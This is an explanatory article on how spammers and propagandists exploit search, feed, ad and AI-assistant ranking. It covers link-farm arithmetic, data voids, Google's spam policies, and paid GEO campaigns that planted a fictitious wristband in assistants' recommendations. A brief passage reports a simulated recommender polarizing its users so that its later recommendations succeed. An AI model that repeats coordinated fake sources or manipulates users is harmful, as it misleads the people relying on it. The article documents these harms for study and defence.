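# How Adversaries Exploit the Objectives of Deployed Ranking, Recommendation and Advertising Systems

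## What it means to exploit a system's objective

Search engines, social media feeds, recommenders and advertising auctions score every candidate item and show people the items that score highest. An outsider who learns what raises the score can use the system to deliver spam, scams or propaganda without breaking into it. Instagram, for example, says on its help page that its ad auction weighs the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and the estimated chance that a given user will do what the advertiser wants. When the ad promotes an investment scam, the advertiser wants people to respond to it, so the auction delivers it to likely responders. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz ran harmless test ads asking people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return. According to the articles on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the ads reached more than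 20,000 Facebook and Instagram users and brought in dozens of inquiries.

### Objectives, proxies and signals

The *objective* of a ranking, recommendation or advertising system is the quantity it maximizes, such as predicted clicks or the value of an auction. TikTok's is fairly typical. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked documents that described it as a weighted sum. The software predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or play a video, and how long the user will watch, then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. A *signal* is one observed input to the objective, such as a like, link, rating or watch time. The *operator* is the company that runs the system and chooses its objective, including the weights.

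Users want videos worth watching. Software cannot directly observe whether a video is worth watching, so the operator uses a measurable stand-in, called a *proxy*, such as likes or minutes watched. Operators are fairly open that proxies are imperfect. *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (Clegg, 2023), written by Meta's president of global affairs, explains that sharing a post often indicates interest in it, but that no single prediction perfectly measures a post's value to someone. Meta therefore combines many predictions, some of them based on user surveys.

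An *adversary* is an outside party who exploits the objective for an end that harms users or other people. Many people respond to an objective without being adversaries. A shopkeeper who rewrites a confusing web page so that it ranks higher, for example, also helps customers. Operators plan for adversaries when they decide what to disclose. Clegg announced that Meta would publish the vast majority of the signals it uses to rank posts from a user's own network on Facebook, but said in the same post that it had to be careful with the signals it uses to catch bad content, because disclosing some of them would help people get around its defenses.

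### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk have usually sorted harms into *accidents*, which nobody intended, and *misuse*, which somebody did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning, used "accident" for unintended and harmful behavior, and named a wrong objective function as one of its causes. A gap between a system's objective and the result its makers wanted is a *misspecification*. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They admit that the term is contentious, since people disagree about what counts as harmful.

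*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that both categories look only at the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that misbehaved. Its main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The paper therefore added a third, *structural* perspective on how incentives and competition produce risk.

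They distinguish the three by asking what would have to change to reduce the risk. For misuse, it is a malicious individual's motives or access, and for an accident, it is an engineer's competence or caution. A risk is structural when changing any one party's behavior would barely change the risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps this test in a newer, four-category scheme. It splits the old accident category into mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realizing it, and misalignment, where the system knowingly does what its developer did not intend.

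In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He argues that "accident" makes a harm sound unforeseeable, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" implies that someone caused exactly the harm they intended. In his view, most of the risk comes from people who don't want to cause harm but accept some danger to others in return for a large benefit to themselves.

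Several readers objected in the comments under Krueger's post. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Byrnes is probably right about ordinary English, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does use "accident" with the connotation that bothers Krueger, applying it to harms that occur although the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. Krueger also asked whether "intended" means that someone sought a result or only that they could predict it, which the choice of word doesn't settle. Krueger's answer was that a known side effect is not an accident.

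Krueger was writing about human extinction, but the complaint applies at least as well to a spammed search engine or an ad auction full of scams. The harm from a scam ad is not an accident, because the scammer means to take people's money. The auction also works as its engineers designed it to, by finding people who are likely to respond to the ad.

"Misuse" is a closer fit but still incomplete. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm. A spammer who publishes a page for a search engine to rank gives the system no instructions, and the user is the one harmed. Anderljung and Hazell's broader wording would include the spammer but not the operator's part, which is that the objective gave the spam a high score. These cases are both misuse and misspecification. The structural category also covers only some of the problem.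 Banning one scammer changes little when others are waiting, but an operator can reduce the harm alone by changing the objective, which would not be possible if the risk were purely structural.

### Goodhart's law

The general reason why a proxy invites this kind of trouble goes by the name of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it to control something. People have since stretched the law to cover almost any measure that goes wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sorted out the mechanisms. They speak of a *regulator*, who has a goal but can only act on a metric, and they count as a Goodhart effect any case in which optimizing breaks the statistical link between the two. Three of their four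 variants need nobody but the regulator:

- *Regressional*: an inexact metric mixes the goal with noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks a lot of noise.
- *Extremal*: hard selection pushes the system into unusual conditions, where the metric no longer tracks the goal as it used to.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises the grades and nobody has learned any more.

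In the fourth variant, *adversarial Goodhart*, another party with different goals breaks the link, knowing which metric the regulator will use. The social scientist Donald Campbell had described the same thing in public administration: the more officials rely on a number for their decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of exploitation, the regulator's metric equals its goal plus an unrelated term, X. In a news feed, X could be how tempting a headline is, regardless of the article's quality. The adversary has its own goal, such as profit, and selects items by the product of profit and X.

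A toy example shows why an adversary might select for the product of profit and X. Suppose that profit and X can each be +2 or −2, independently, which gives four kinds of post. The product is +4 for two of them: profitable posts with tempting headlines, and loss-making posts with dull ones. An adversary who publishes equal numbers of these two kinds would break even on average if the feed showed them all equally. But the feed ranks by a score that includes X, so it shows the tempting posts and buries the dull ones, and all of this adversary's tempting posts are profitable. The adversary's selection rule is uncorrelated with profit across all possible posts, but the operator's own ranking creates a positive correlation among the posts that the feed shows.

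A real spammer would skip the loss-making posts. The model shows more generally that the adversary's rule can be worthless by itself and become useful only because someone else is optimizing a known metric. Even weak selection by the adversary can make the regulator's much stronger selection serve the adversary's purpose.

Manheim and Garrabrant include a second kind of case under the same heading, in which the regulator gives other people a reason to raise the metric by rewarding them for it. They call these cases *cobra effects*, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. The breeders wanted the money and had no objection to the policy. Ranking systems produce both kinds of behavior. A propagandist uses the feed to pursue a goal that comes from outside it, while a clickbait publisher may want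 only the traffic the feed provides.

Goodhart has since applied his law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a predictor that learns from clean data and then meets people who alter their own inputs, at a known cost, to change the prediction. Penalized regressions, a standard family of methods that keep a model's coefficients small, give biased predictions under those conditions. For some kinds of manipulation cost, training can correct the bias by evaluating each candidate set of coefficients on the data as people would manipulate it if those coefficients were in use. This correction requires knowing the cost of manipulation, which an operator facing anonymous spammers can at best estimate.

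### When several parties optimize at once

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extended the classification to systems in which several agents pursue their own goals. Some of the resulting failures involve no bad intent. For example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon once reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Three of the failure modes, however, involve an opponent and a victim.

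In *adversarial misalignment*, the victim doesn't fully understand how others can influence the system, and the opponent selects situations that the victim handles badly. Manheim's example is Enron, the American energy company. Some electricity markets set prices using an optimization program with publicly known criteria. An owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance so that the program sets prices that suit the owner, and Manheim says Enron did this legally. The owner doesn't need to submit false data, because a real maintenance shutdown also changes the price.

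*Input spoofing* means feeding the victim false evidence. A seller can post fake reviews, or one party can run many fake accounts (*Sybils*) that pass for independent users. In a closely related tactic, *filtering*, the opponent hides true evidence, for instance by trading in private venues so that other traders never see the trades.

*Goal co-option* requires control over the system that the victim runs on or relies on. The opponent can then rewrite the victim's reward function, or tamper with its output or training data. In one attack that Manheim cites, researchers flipped a limited number of a classifier's training labels, which severely degraded its performance.

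The difference between misalignment and spoofing can be small. Manheim shows this with a trading tactic called momentum ignition, in which a trader sets off a price movement and profits from those who follow it. A trader who does this with real purchases exploits how other traders react, while one who uses orders he cancels a moment later is spoofing, which is illegal. The same distinction applies to ranking systems. A headline that gets real people to click can raise the click count by as much as a thousand fake accounts clicking on a dull headline, but removing every fake account stops only the fake clicks.

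Manheim also suggests why these systems are good targets. Designers often treat other agents' behavior as noise or assume that no adversary exists. Opportunities for exploitation also grow as the environment becomes more complex and as the agent and its reward function become simpler. A system that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of clicks and likes among billions of people is a very simple agent in a very complex environment.

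### Where the subject ends

Misalignment and spoofing both work through the objective, while goal co-option requires control of the machinery and belongs to computer security. Three other kinds of harm look similar but are distinct. The first is account theft, in which a thief breaks in and trades on a real person's reputation, with or without help from a ranking. One thief took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account, and the recruiter's colleagues then lost money to a cryptocurrency scam (a case on the Pulitzer Prizes page). The second is hiding instructions in a web page for a language model to obey. This gives the model orders, whereas the adversaries here supply content that the system rewards by its ordinary standards. The third is a recommender manipulating its users with no outsider involved. In a simulation reported in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*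 (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), a standard learning algorithm polarized simulated users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more often.

### What makes a signal exploitable

Some signals are much easier to exploit than others, and two properties account for most of the difference. Milli and colleagues call one of them *value-faithfulness*, which is how well a signal distinguishes content that users value from content they don't. They use "value" to mean what a user would think on reflection rather than on impulse. A like is more faithful than a click, because people click on both good and bad items but mostly like only the good ones.

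The other is *strategy-robustness*, or how hard a signal is to manipulate. Clicks also do badly on this measure, since a producer can write a more enticing title without changing the content. Milli and colleagues cite YouTube, which began relying less on views and more on explicit reactions, such as likes and dislikes, to curb clickbait titles.

A signal can have one of these properties without the other, because value-faithfulness describes how users behave when nobody is trying to influence the signal. Star ratings from real buyers may track quality closely, but a seller with a hundred fake accounts can easily post a hundred fake ratings. An hour of a real person's attention is far harder to get, though the person may later regret spending it.

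## Search engines: manufactured links and pages

A search engine is designed to rank the most relevant and reliable pages for a query first. The signals it uses for ranking include the words on a page and the links to it. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* defines spam as techniques that "attempt to mimic these signals" without delivering the quality the signals are meant to indicate.

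The words on a page are the easiest ranking signal to fake. A program that measures relevance by counting words will give a high score to a page that repeats "cheap flights" fifty times. This practice is called *keyword stuffing*, and Google's spam policies still list it, with blocks of city names as one example.

Links were a better signal because, before search engines counted them, people mostly linked to pages they thought their readers should see. Links therefore reflected many independent opinions, much like citations in academic papers, and were a fairly good guide to a page's value. But they were easy to manipulate, because anyone with a website can make a link.

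### PageRank

PageRank, which Google's founders developed at Stanford in the late 1990s, turns links into a score. A page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it. For a page j,

p(j) = c × Σ p(i)/out(i) + (1 − c)/N

Here p(j) is the score of page j, and the sum runs over every page i that links to j. The number of links on page i is out(i), and each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. N is the total number of pages. The damping factor c is between 0 and 1, usually about 0.85.

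A page's PageRank is the share of time a random surfer spends on it. At each step, the surfer follows a random link from the current page with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the scores add up to 1, and the average score is 1/N, where N is the number of pages.

The last term, (1 − c)/N, is the weak point because every page gets this small amount even if nobody links to it. Someone who publishes a thousand worthless pages collects it a thousand times and can pass most of the total to a single page through links.

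### The arithmetic of a link farm

*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) calculates how much a spammer can gain this way. In its model, the spammer owns one *target* page, which is meant to rank highly, and k *boosting* pages, which exist only to help it. Hosting and domain fees limit k. The spammer may also have outside links, obtained for example by posting on an unmoderated bulletin board, and λ is the PageRank that arrives through them.

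They proved that the target does best when every boosting page links only to the target, the target links only to boosting pages, and all the outside links point to the target. Suppose the target links to all k boosting pages. Each of them receives a k-th of the target's score, so if the target scores p₀, a boosting page scores

b = c × p₀/k + (1 − c)/N

The target in turn receives everything the k boosting pages have to pass on, plus the outside inflow:

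p₀ = c × (λ + k × b) + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for p₀ gives

p₀ = cλ/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85, a thousand boosting pages and no outside links, the target scores 851/1.85 ≈ 460 times the average of 1/N. Each boosting page scores 0.54/N. The farm's 1,001 pages together score 1,001/N, exactly what 1,001 average pages would, but almost half of that PageRank is on the target.

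Without its links back to the boosting pages, the target would score only about 128/N, because a surfer who reached it would have no way to stay in the farm.

Outside links are even more valuable. If a page with 100 times the average score has ten links and one of them points to the target, that link passes on 10/N, the same amount the target would gain from 67 extra boosting pages. A spammer therefore has good reason to pay for a link from a respected site.

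Spammers can also gain by cooperating. If two of them each own a farm of a thousand pages, they can link their two targets to each other and remove the links back to the boosting pages. Each target's score then rises from 460/N to 851/N. The total for the two farms stays the same, but less of it goes to the boosting pages, which nobody needs to find. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered whether publishing these techniques would help spammers, and replied that spammers were already using all of them widely.

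The model covers only PageRank, which search engines combine with other signals. A score of 460 times the average is far below that of the most-linked sites, though it could be enough to rank well for a query with weak competition. One proposed remedy, TrustRank, restricts the surfer's random jumps to sites that people have vetted, so new pages no longer get a score just for existing.

### Bought links and Google bombs

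Google's spam policies also forbid exchanging money, services or free products for links that affect ranking. Sites may carry paid links if they mark them as sponsored in the page's code, telling Google not to count them as recommendations.

In February 2011 David Segal reported in the *New York Times* that the American department store J. C. Penney had ranked first on Google for words like "dresses" and "bedding" over the holiday season. An expert the newspaper consulted found about two thousand pages that linked to the store with such phrases, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Penney denied any part in placing the links. Google demoted the store in its search results after the newspaper showed Google the evidence.

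Search engines also treat the text of a link as a description of the page it leads to. In a *Google bomb*, many people agree to link to the same page with the same words. Bloggers did this in 2003 and made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure", although the biography didn't contain the phrase. The bloggers were real people with real websites, but they coordinated their links, and Google's ranking relied on people choosing their links independently. In 2007 Google changed its link analysis to stop most such pranks.

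### Data voids

"Miserable failure" was an easy target partly because no other page was competing for it. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and danah boyd of the research institute Data & Society described the general problem in their report *Data Voids*, first published in 2018. A *data void* is a query for which little good content exists. The search engine still ranks something first, so an adversary who publishes early can take the top spot with very little effort.

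Breaking news often creates a void. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, until a gunman killed more than twenty people in a church there in November 2017. Searches then surged before reporters had published much, and people trying to tie the gunman to left-wing activists rushed to fill the void. Adversaries can also create a void by coining a term, such as "crisis actor" for a supposedly fake victim, publishing plenty of material that uses it, and then trying to get journalists to repeat it so that the public looks it up.

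Data voids can mislead even readers who check what they read. In experiments for *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Aslett and colleagues asked some participants to search online before judging whether recent news articles were true. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, and the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources.

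Better ranking can't do much when few good pages match a search, since the engine can only choose among pages that exist. Google has instead added notices to some results pages, warning that results are changing quickly or that it found few good ones.

### What studies found in drug and product searches

Illegal pharmacies have used the reputations of other websites to rank in search results. In a *search-redirection attack*, hackers break into a well-ranked website and plant code that redirects visitors to a pharmacy if they arrive from a drug-related search. Other visitors see the normal site, so its owner may not notice. The hackers do not tamper with the search engine, which keeps ranking the site highly because of its reputation.

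Leontiadis, Moore and Christin measured search-redirection attacks in a 2011 paper. They ran 218 drug-related queries every day for nine months in 2010 and 2011. About a third of the results were hacked sites that redirected to pharmacies. More than 7,000 hacked sites redirected to only a few hundred pharmacies, and the infections lasted longest on university sites and sites with high PageRank. The researchers estimated that between 0.3% and 3% of the searches led to a sale, and that these attacks led to more illegal drug sales than email spam did.

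Those figures are old, and drugs are an unusually lucrative subject. Product reviews are more ordinary. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) followed the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which pay the reviewer a commission on sales, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages also tended to be more heavily optimized for search and to show signs of poorer writing. These findings suggest that the rankings favored reviewers who worked hardest at ranking. They don't show that most results were spam, because a review with an affiliate link can still be honest. The search engines made changes to counter review spam, which helped, but mostly for a short time.

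### Machine-written pages

Producing a thousand web pages used to require a lot of writing or crude copying, but language models can now produce a thousand readable ones with little effort. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share is growing by about eight percentage points a year. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the lowest PageRank and 11.6% on those with the highest. A search engine that favors well-linked sites should therefore show fewer of these pages than a random sample of the web would.

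Studies of actual search results are less reassuring. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites whose prose is mostly machine-written. Between February and August 2025, the study searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles and ran a detector on 15 pages from each site that had enough usable text. Of 18,169 such sites, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one mostly machine-written site appeared in the top 20 results for about two-thirds of the queries.

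The detector rarely flags human writing. It wrongly flagged about 0.12% of sites archived in 2014, before language models were in common use. One of these was a site that hosts the Bible, which appears so often in models' training data that the detector rates its text as predictable. The detector misses text from the newest models, so He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds. In a sample of the wider web from January to July 2026, they found that 20.9% of sites were mostly machine-written. Comparing this share with the one for Bing doesn't show that Bing was filtering such sites out, because the Bing data are about a year older and the share was rising throughout.

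An earlier study, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), directly compared Bing's results with a random sample of the web and got the opposite result. About 10% of the sites in Bing's results were mostly machine-written, against 4.3% in the random sample. Some of that gap is probably because the random sample included more than a thousand sites crawled before ChatGPT existed. The study also found no significant sign that Bing ranked machine-written sites lower than the rest.

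None of this measures spam itself, because a machine-written page can be accurate and harmless, such as a plumber's chatbot-written page about blocked drains. But He and Govindan found that the machine-written sites were more likely than others to sell something and less likely to offer subscriptions or other reasons to return, and that many of them shared an owner. That pattern fits a business that depends on one-off visits from search. Some people now also write pages for AI assistants to cite, and Google has expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results.

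### Google's spam policies

In March 2024 Google announced three new policies alongside a change to its ranking (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). One covers *scaled content abuse*, which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value for users. It applies whether software or people write the pages, so Google does not have to prove that a page is machine-written. Another covers *expired domain abuse*, which means buying a lapsed web address for the reputation it still has. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

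The third policy concerns *site reputation abuse*, which the search industry calls "parasite SEO" (search engine optimization). A site with a good reputation publishes someone else's pages, usually for money, so that they rank better than they would elsewhere. This works because Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on the same domain, which is a sensible proxy only as long as the site's owner chooses what to publish rather than renting out space.

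Google reported in April 2024 that people would see 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results, slightly better than the 40% it had predicted. It attributed the reduction to the ranking change together with earlier efforts, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the spam policies. Google didn't publish a method for outsiders to check the figure. The machine-written sites in the 2025 studies were on Bing, so they don't establish how well Google's policies worked.

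### The dispute over rented reputation

The site reputation abuse policy soon became the most contested of the three. Google enforced it through *manual actions*, in which a human reviewer penalizes part of a site. In November 2024 Google tightened the policy to prohibit third-party content meant to exploit the host site's ranking, regardless of the host's involvement. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google also warned that moving penalized pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site might count as an attempt to get around the policy.

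Publishers said that the policy punished normal business. Many newspapers earn money from coupon pages, sponsored sections and product reviews that they run with commercial partners. A manual action could remove one of these from search almost overnight, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. The publishers had a reasonable case, at least against the November version. A coupon page that a newspaper's staff check and stand behind is quite different from one they have never looked at, but both involve a third party and benefit from the newspaper's name.

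On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. The law requires Google to treat publishers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission thought the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". Google called the investigation misguided and said it risked making search results worse.

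Google offered concessions in May 2026 and changed the policy in August. Under the *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions stopped affecting results on August 30 for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those users, Google may treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that it gradually comes to rank on its own merits. The penalties continue elsewhere, so the same page can rank much higher in Madrid than in Chicago.

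Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares a manual action to an intervention against a ranking, and separation to the withdrawal of a subsidy. Both may eventually have much the same effect on a casino page on a newspaper's site. Separation fixes the problem more directly, because it removes the mistaken presumption that made the space worth renting. It also does less damage when Google misjudges a legitimate section, which can still rank if it is good. But Google says that a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, so a spammer who needs only a few weeks of traffic may still profit.

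Google also gave reviewers everywhere more detailed criteria, which reverse much of the November 2024 position. Reviewers now consider whether the host site contributed enough to the content or supervised it closely enough, whether the design matches the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for the page, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. In Google's examples, a coupon section that a publisher curates with a partner is probably acceptable, but an unsigned article about CBD oil that was copied from a marketplace and can't be reached from the publication's menus is probably a violation. Publishers who disagree with a decision can ask Google to reconsider, and some can then take the dispute to mediation.

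A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). He didn't say the investigation was over. The Commission plans to monitor how Google applies the new rules, and it can still fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Digital Markets Act.

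## AI assistants: content written to be cited

An AI assistant with web search, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Baidu's Wenxin, reads some of the search results for the user and writes one answer with a few references. A user who trusts the answer may never open the references, so a page can influence people who never see it. According to a Chinese report cited in *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI services by mid-2026, and 76% of them used the services to answer questions.

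### From question to answer

The steps between a question and an answer select for different things:

1. *Search.* The assistant turns the question into search queries. Pages do well here for much the same reasons as in an ordinary search engine, such as matching the query and appearing on a site with a good reputation.
2. *Retrieval.* Software passes the text of some of the pages it found to a language model. A page that doesn't make this shortlist can't affect the answer.
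3. *Writing.* The model compares the pages and composes an answer. Claims do well if they seem to fit the question and to have support.
4. *References.* The assistant lists some of the pages as sources, which makes the answer look checked.

An adversary's page has to get through the first three steps to affect the answer, and a change that helps the page at one step can hurt it at another. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which the search stages wiped out the gains that rewritten pages had made at the writing step.

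The writing step has no published formula like TikTok's weighted sum. The model's preferences come from its training, and even the operator may not be able to list them. But an adversary can learn a lot about them by asking the assistant questions and seeing which pages it cites.

### Why a few agreeing pages can become the answer

A language model can judge a wristband only by comparing the claims on different pages, so agreement between pages is a natural signal of truth. Suppose that one of two brands is better, that a reader has no idea which, and that each reviewer independently picks the better one 70% of the time. If three reviewers pick the same brand, the chance that they are right is 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of the reviews are copies of the third, the chance is still only 70%.

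Models tend to give the copies extra weight anyway. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on made-up facts on which sources disagreed. The models preferred the more credible sources, but repeating a claim could reverse that preference. Telling the models to consider credibility didn't fully fix the problem. Extra training did much better, though only in this artificial setting, where deleting the duplicates would also have worked.

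Deleting duplicates is harder on the real web, because one company can publish the same claim in many wordings. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased documents making one argument outweighed documents that offered distinct support. It also cites a finding that duplicates and paraphrases did little to improve the accuracy of answers, while diverse documents helped a lot. In the terms used for feeds and search engines, agreement is a fairly value-faithful signal when pages are independent, but it isn't strategy-robust, because a single author can fake it.

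### Generative engine optimization

*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues set out the idea in 2024 and found that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could make it considerably more visible in generated answers.

Much of the content written to be cited is harmless. A manufacturer that adds a clear table of which phones its charger fits makes the page easier for both people and assistants to use. Advertising agencies sell GEO openly. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one Chinese provider quoted 3,600 yuan (about $520) per quarter for a single keyword and promised that the client would appear in several assistants' recommendations within seven working days.

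Nobody seems to know how large the industry is. Lv quotes an estimate of $11.3 billion for the world market in 2025, while Caixin Global quotes another firm's forecast of only $7.3 billion for 2031, even after years of rapid growth.

GEO becomes abusive when the content is false or when one paid source poses as many independent ones. The harm can be greater than a bad purchase. Caixin Global reports that listed companies in China meet GEO vendors before their earnings releases to plan what assistants will tell investors. The vendors record how assistants answer likely questions, then write articles that favor the client's version and spread them across the sites that assistants read.

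### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every March, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV airs a consumer-rights gala that exposes dishonest businesses. In 2026, one segment showed how to get assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告* reprints CCTV's account.

An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an e-commerce site. He made up a fictitious smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and typed in its features. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fake customer feedback and a fake score that put the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of the articles from self-publishing accounts that the insider had prepared.

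Two hours later he asked an assistant about the Apollo-9. The assistant relied on a single article posted that morning. It praised the wristband's health monitoring, repeated the invented claims about "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life, and said the device would suit older people and health enthusiasts.

This first test was easy because the question named the product and nobody else had written about it. The insider had created a data void and filled it himself. His second test is more worrying. Over three days he published 11 articles: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and one user review. He said the articles had to be numerous and varied so that a model could check them against each other. He then asked for health wristband recommendations without mentioning the Apollo-9. Two assistants put it near the top of their lists, although plenty of real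 wristbands were available.

CCTV didn't name the assistants or say how many the insider tried, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the trick works. CCTV's account of the Apollo-9 mentions only ordinary articles, but some commentary made the trick sound more technical. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, described the wider practice as embedding hidden instructions.

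According to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), ByteDance responded that such systems did not affect its assistant, Doubao, and Alibaba said that similar technologies did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba may well be right, but its reply doesn't address the problem, because a model can reason well from the pages it receives and still recommend a fictional wristband if those pages are fictional.

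The founder of the company behind the software told CCTV that every business loves the practice and hopes nobody else will use it. He added that some clients pay for articles that smear competitors.

### A paid network and the answers it reached

Tang and colleagues looked for the same kind of business at scale. They paid a commercial GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company. This confirmed that two accounts carried paid articles, one on the video platform Bilibili and the other on the news platform 360kuai, but they had to infer everything else.

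A paid article has to name the client, which gave the researchers a trail to follow. They extracted likely clients from the accounts' titles, searched for those names and examined the other accounts that used them. An account counted as part of the network if it had posted since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination:

- It promoted at least two clients.
- It used the same or nearly the same title as another account promoting the same client.
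- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The researchers then searched the new accounts for more clients and repeated the process. They found 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baidu's self-publishing platform, Baijiahao. They analyzed 1,985 of the accounts in detail and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion.

The accounts had few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili, and most published a promotional article as their first post. The articles mostly promoted ordinary goods and services, such as skincare and exam preparation, rather than the gambling and counterfeit goods common in search spam. As Chinese assistants added web search, the network moved toward articles that rank products and answer buyers' questions, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best. These rose from 16% of the promotional articles on its main Bilibili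 accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

The count of accounts is uncertain because the search probably missed about a third of the reachable Bilibili accounts and may have included some ordinary ones. When a human annotator checked a sample of 72 accounts, the rule accepted 60 of the 65 that the annotator placed in the network, but also 5 of the 7 that the annotator considered ordinary.

To see whether the articles reached users, Tang and colleagues asked nine Chinese and American assistants ten questions taken from the kinds of titles the network used. One question asked for a good GEO vendor. For the other nine, the assistants cited 1,580 pages that the researchers could open. The share attributable to the network depends on how strictly one counts:

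| What counts as the network's page | All nine assistants | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| As above, or it appears to be a copy of a network article or names a network account as its author | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| As above, or it mentions the client at all | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The last row includes genuine coverage of the clients, so 20% is an upper limit for these questions. The figures don't describe shopping questions in general, because the researchers chose subjects that the network was targeting. The ChatGPT column is a poor guide to the current product, since the study used 2024 versions of GPT-4o through an API.

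Wenxin's share was high because it drew more than a quarter of its citations from Baijiahao, which, like Wenxin, belongs to Baidu. A GEO vendor can post on a platform that an assistant already searches, whereas link farmers have to build websites and links. Most other assistants found the network's articles through copies on other sites.

Articles about one bicycle maker show how such content can affect an AI assistant's answer. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles about the company, many describing a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle brands, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

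### Why naming a client doesn't prove influence

Tang and colleagues ran a second test on 14 clients with long campaigns. They asked eight assistants one question about each client's product category, three times each, and compared the client with a leading brand that the network did not promote. The client appeared in 52% of the 334 answers and the category leader in 68%. Apparently, a little-known brand can buy most of a market leader's visibility.

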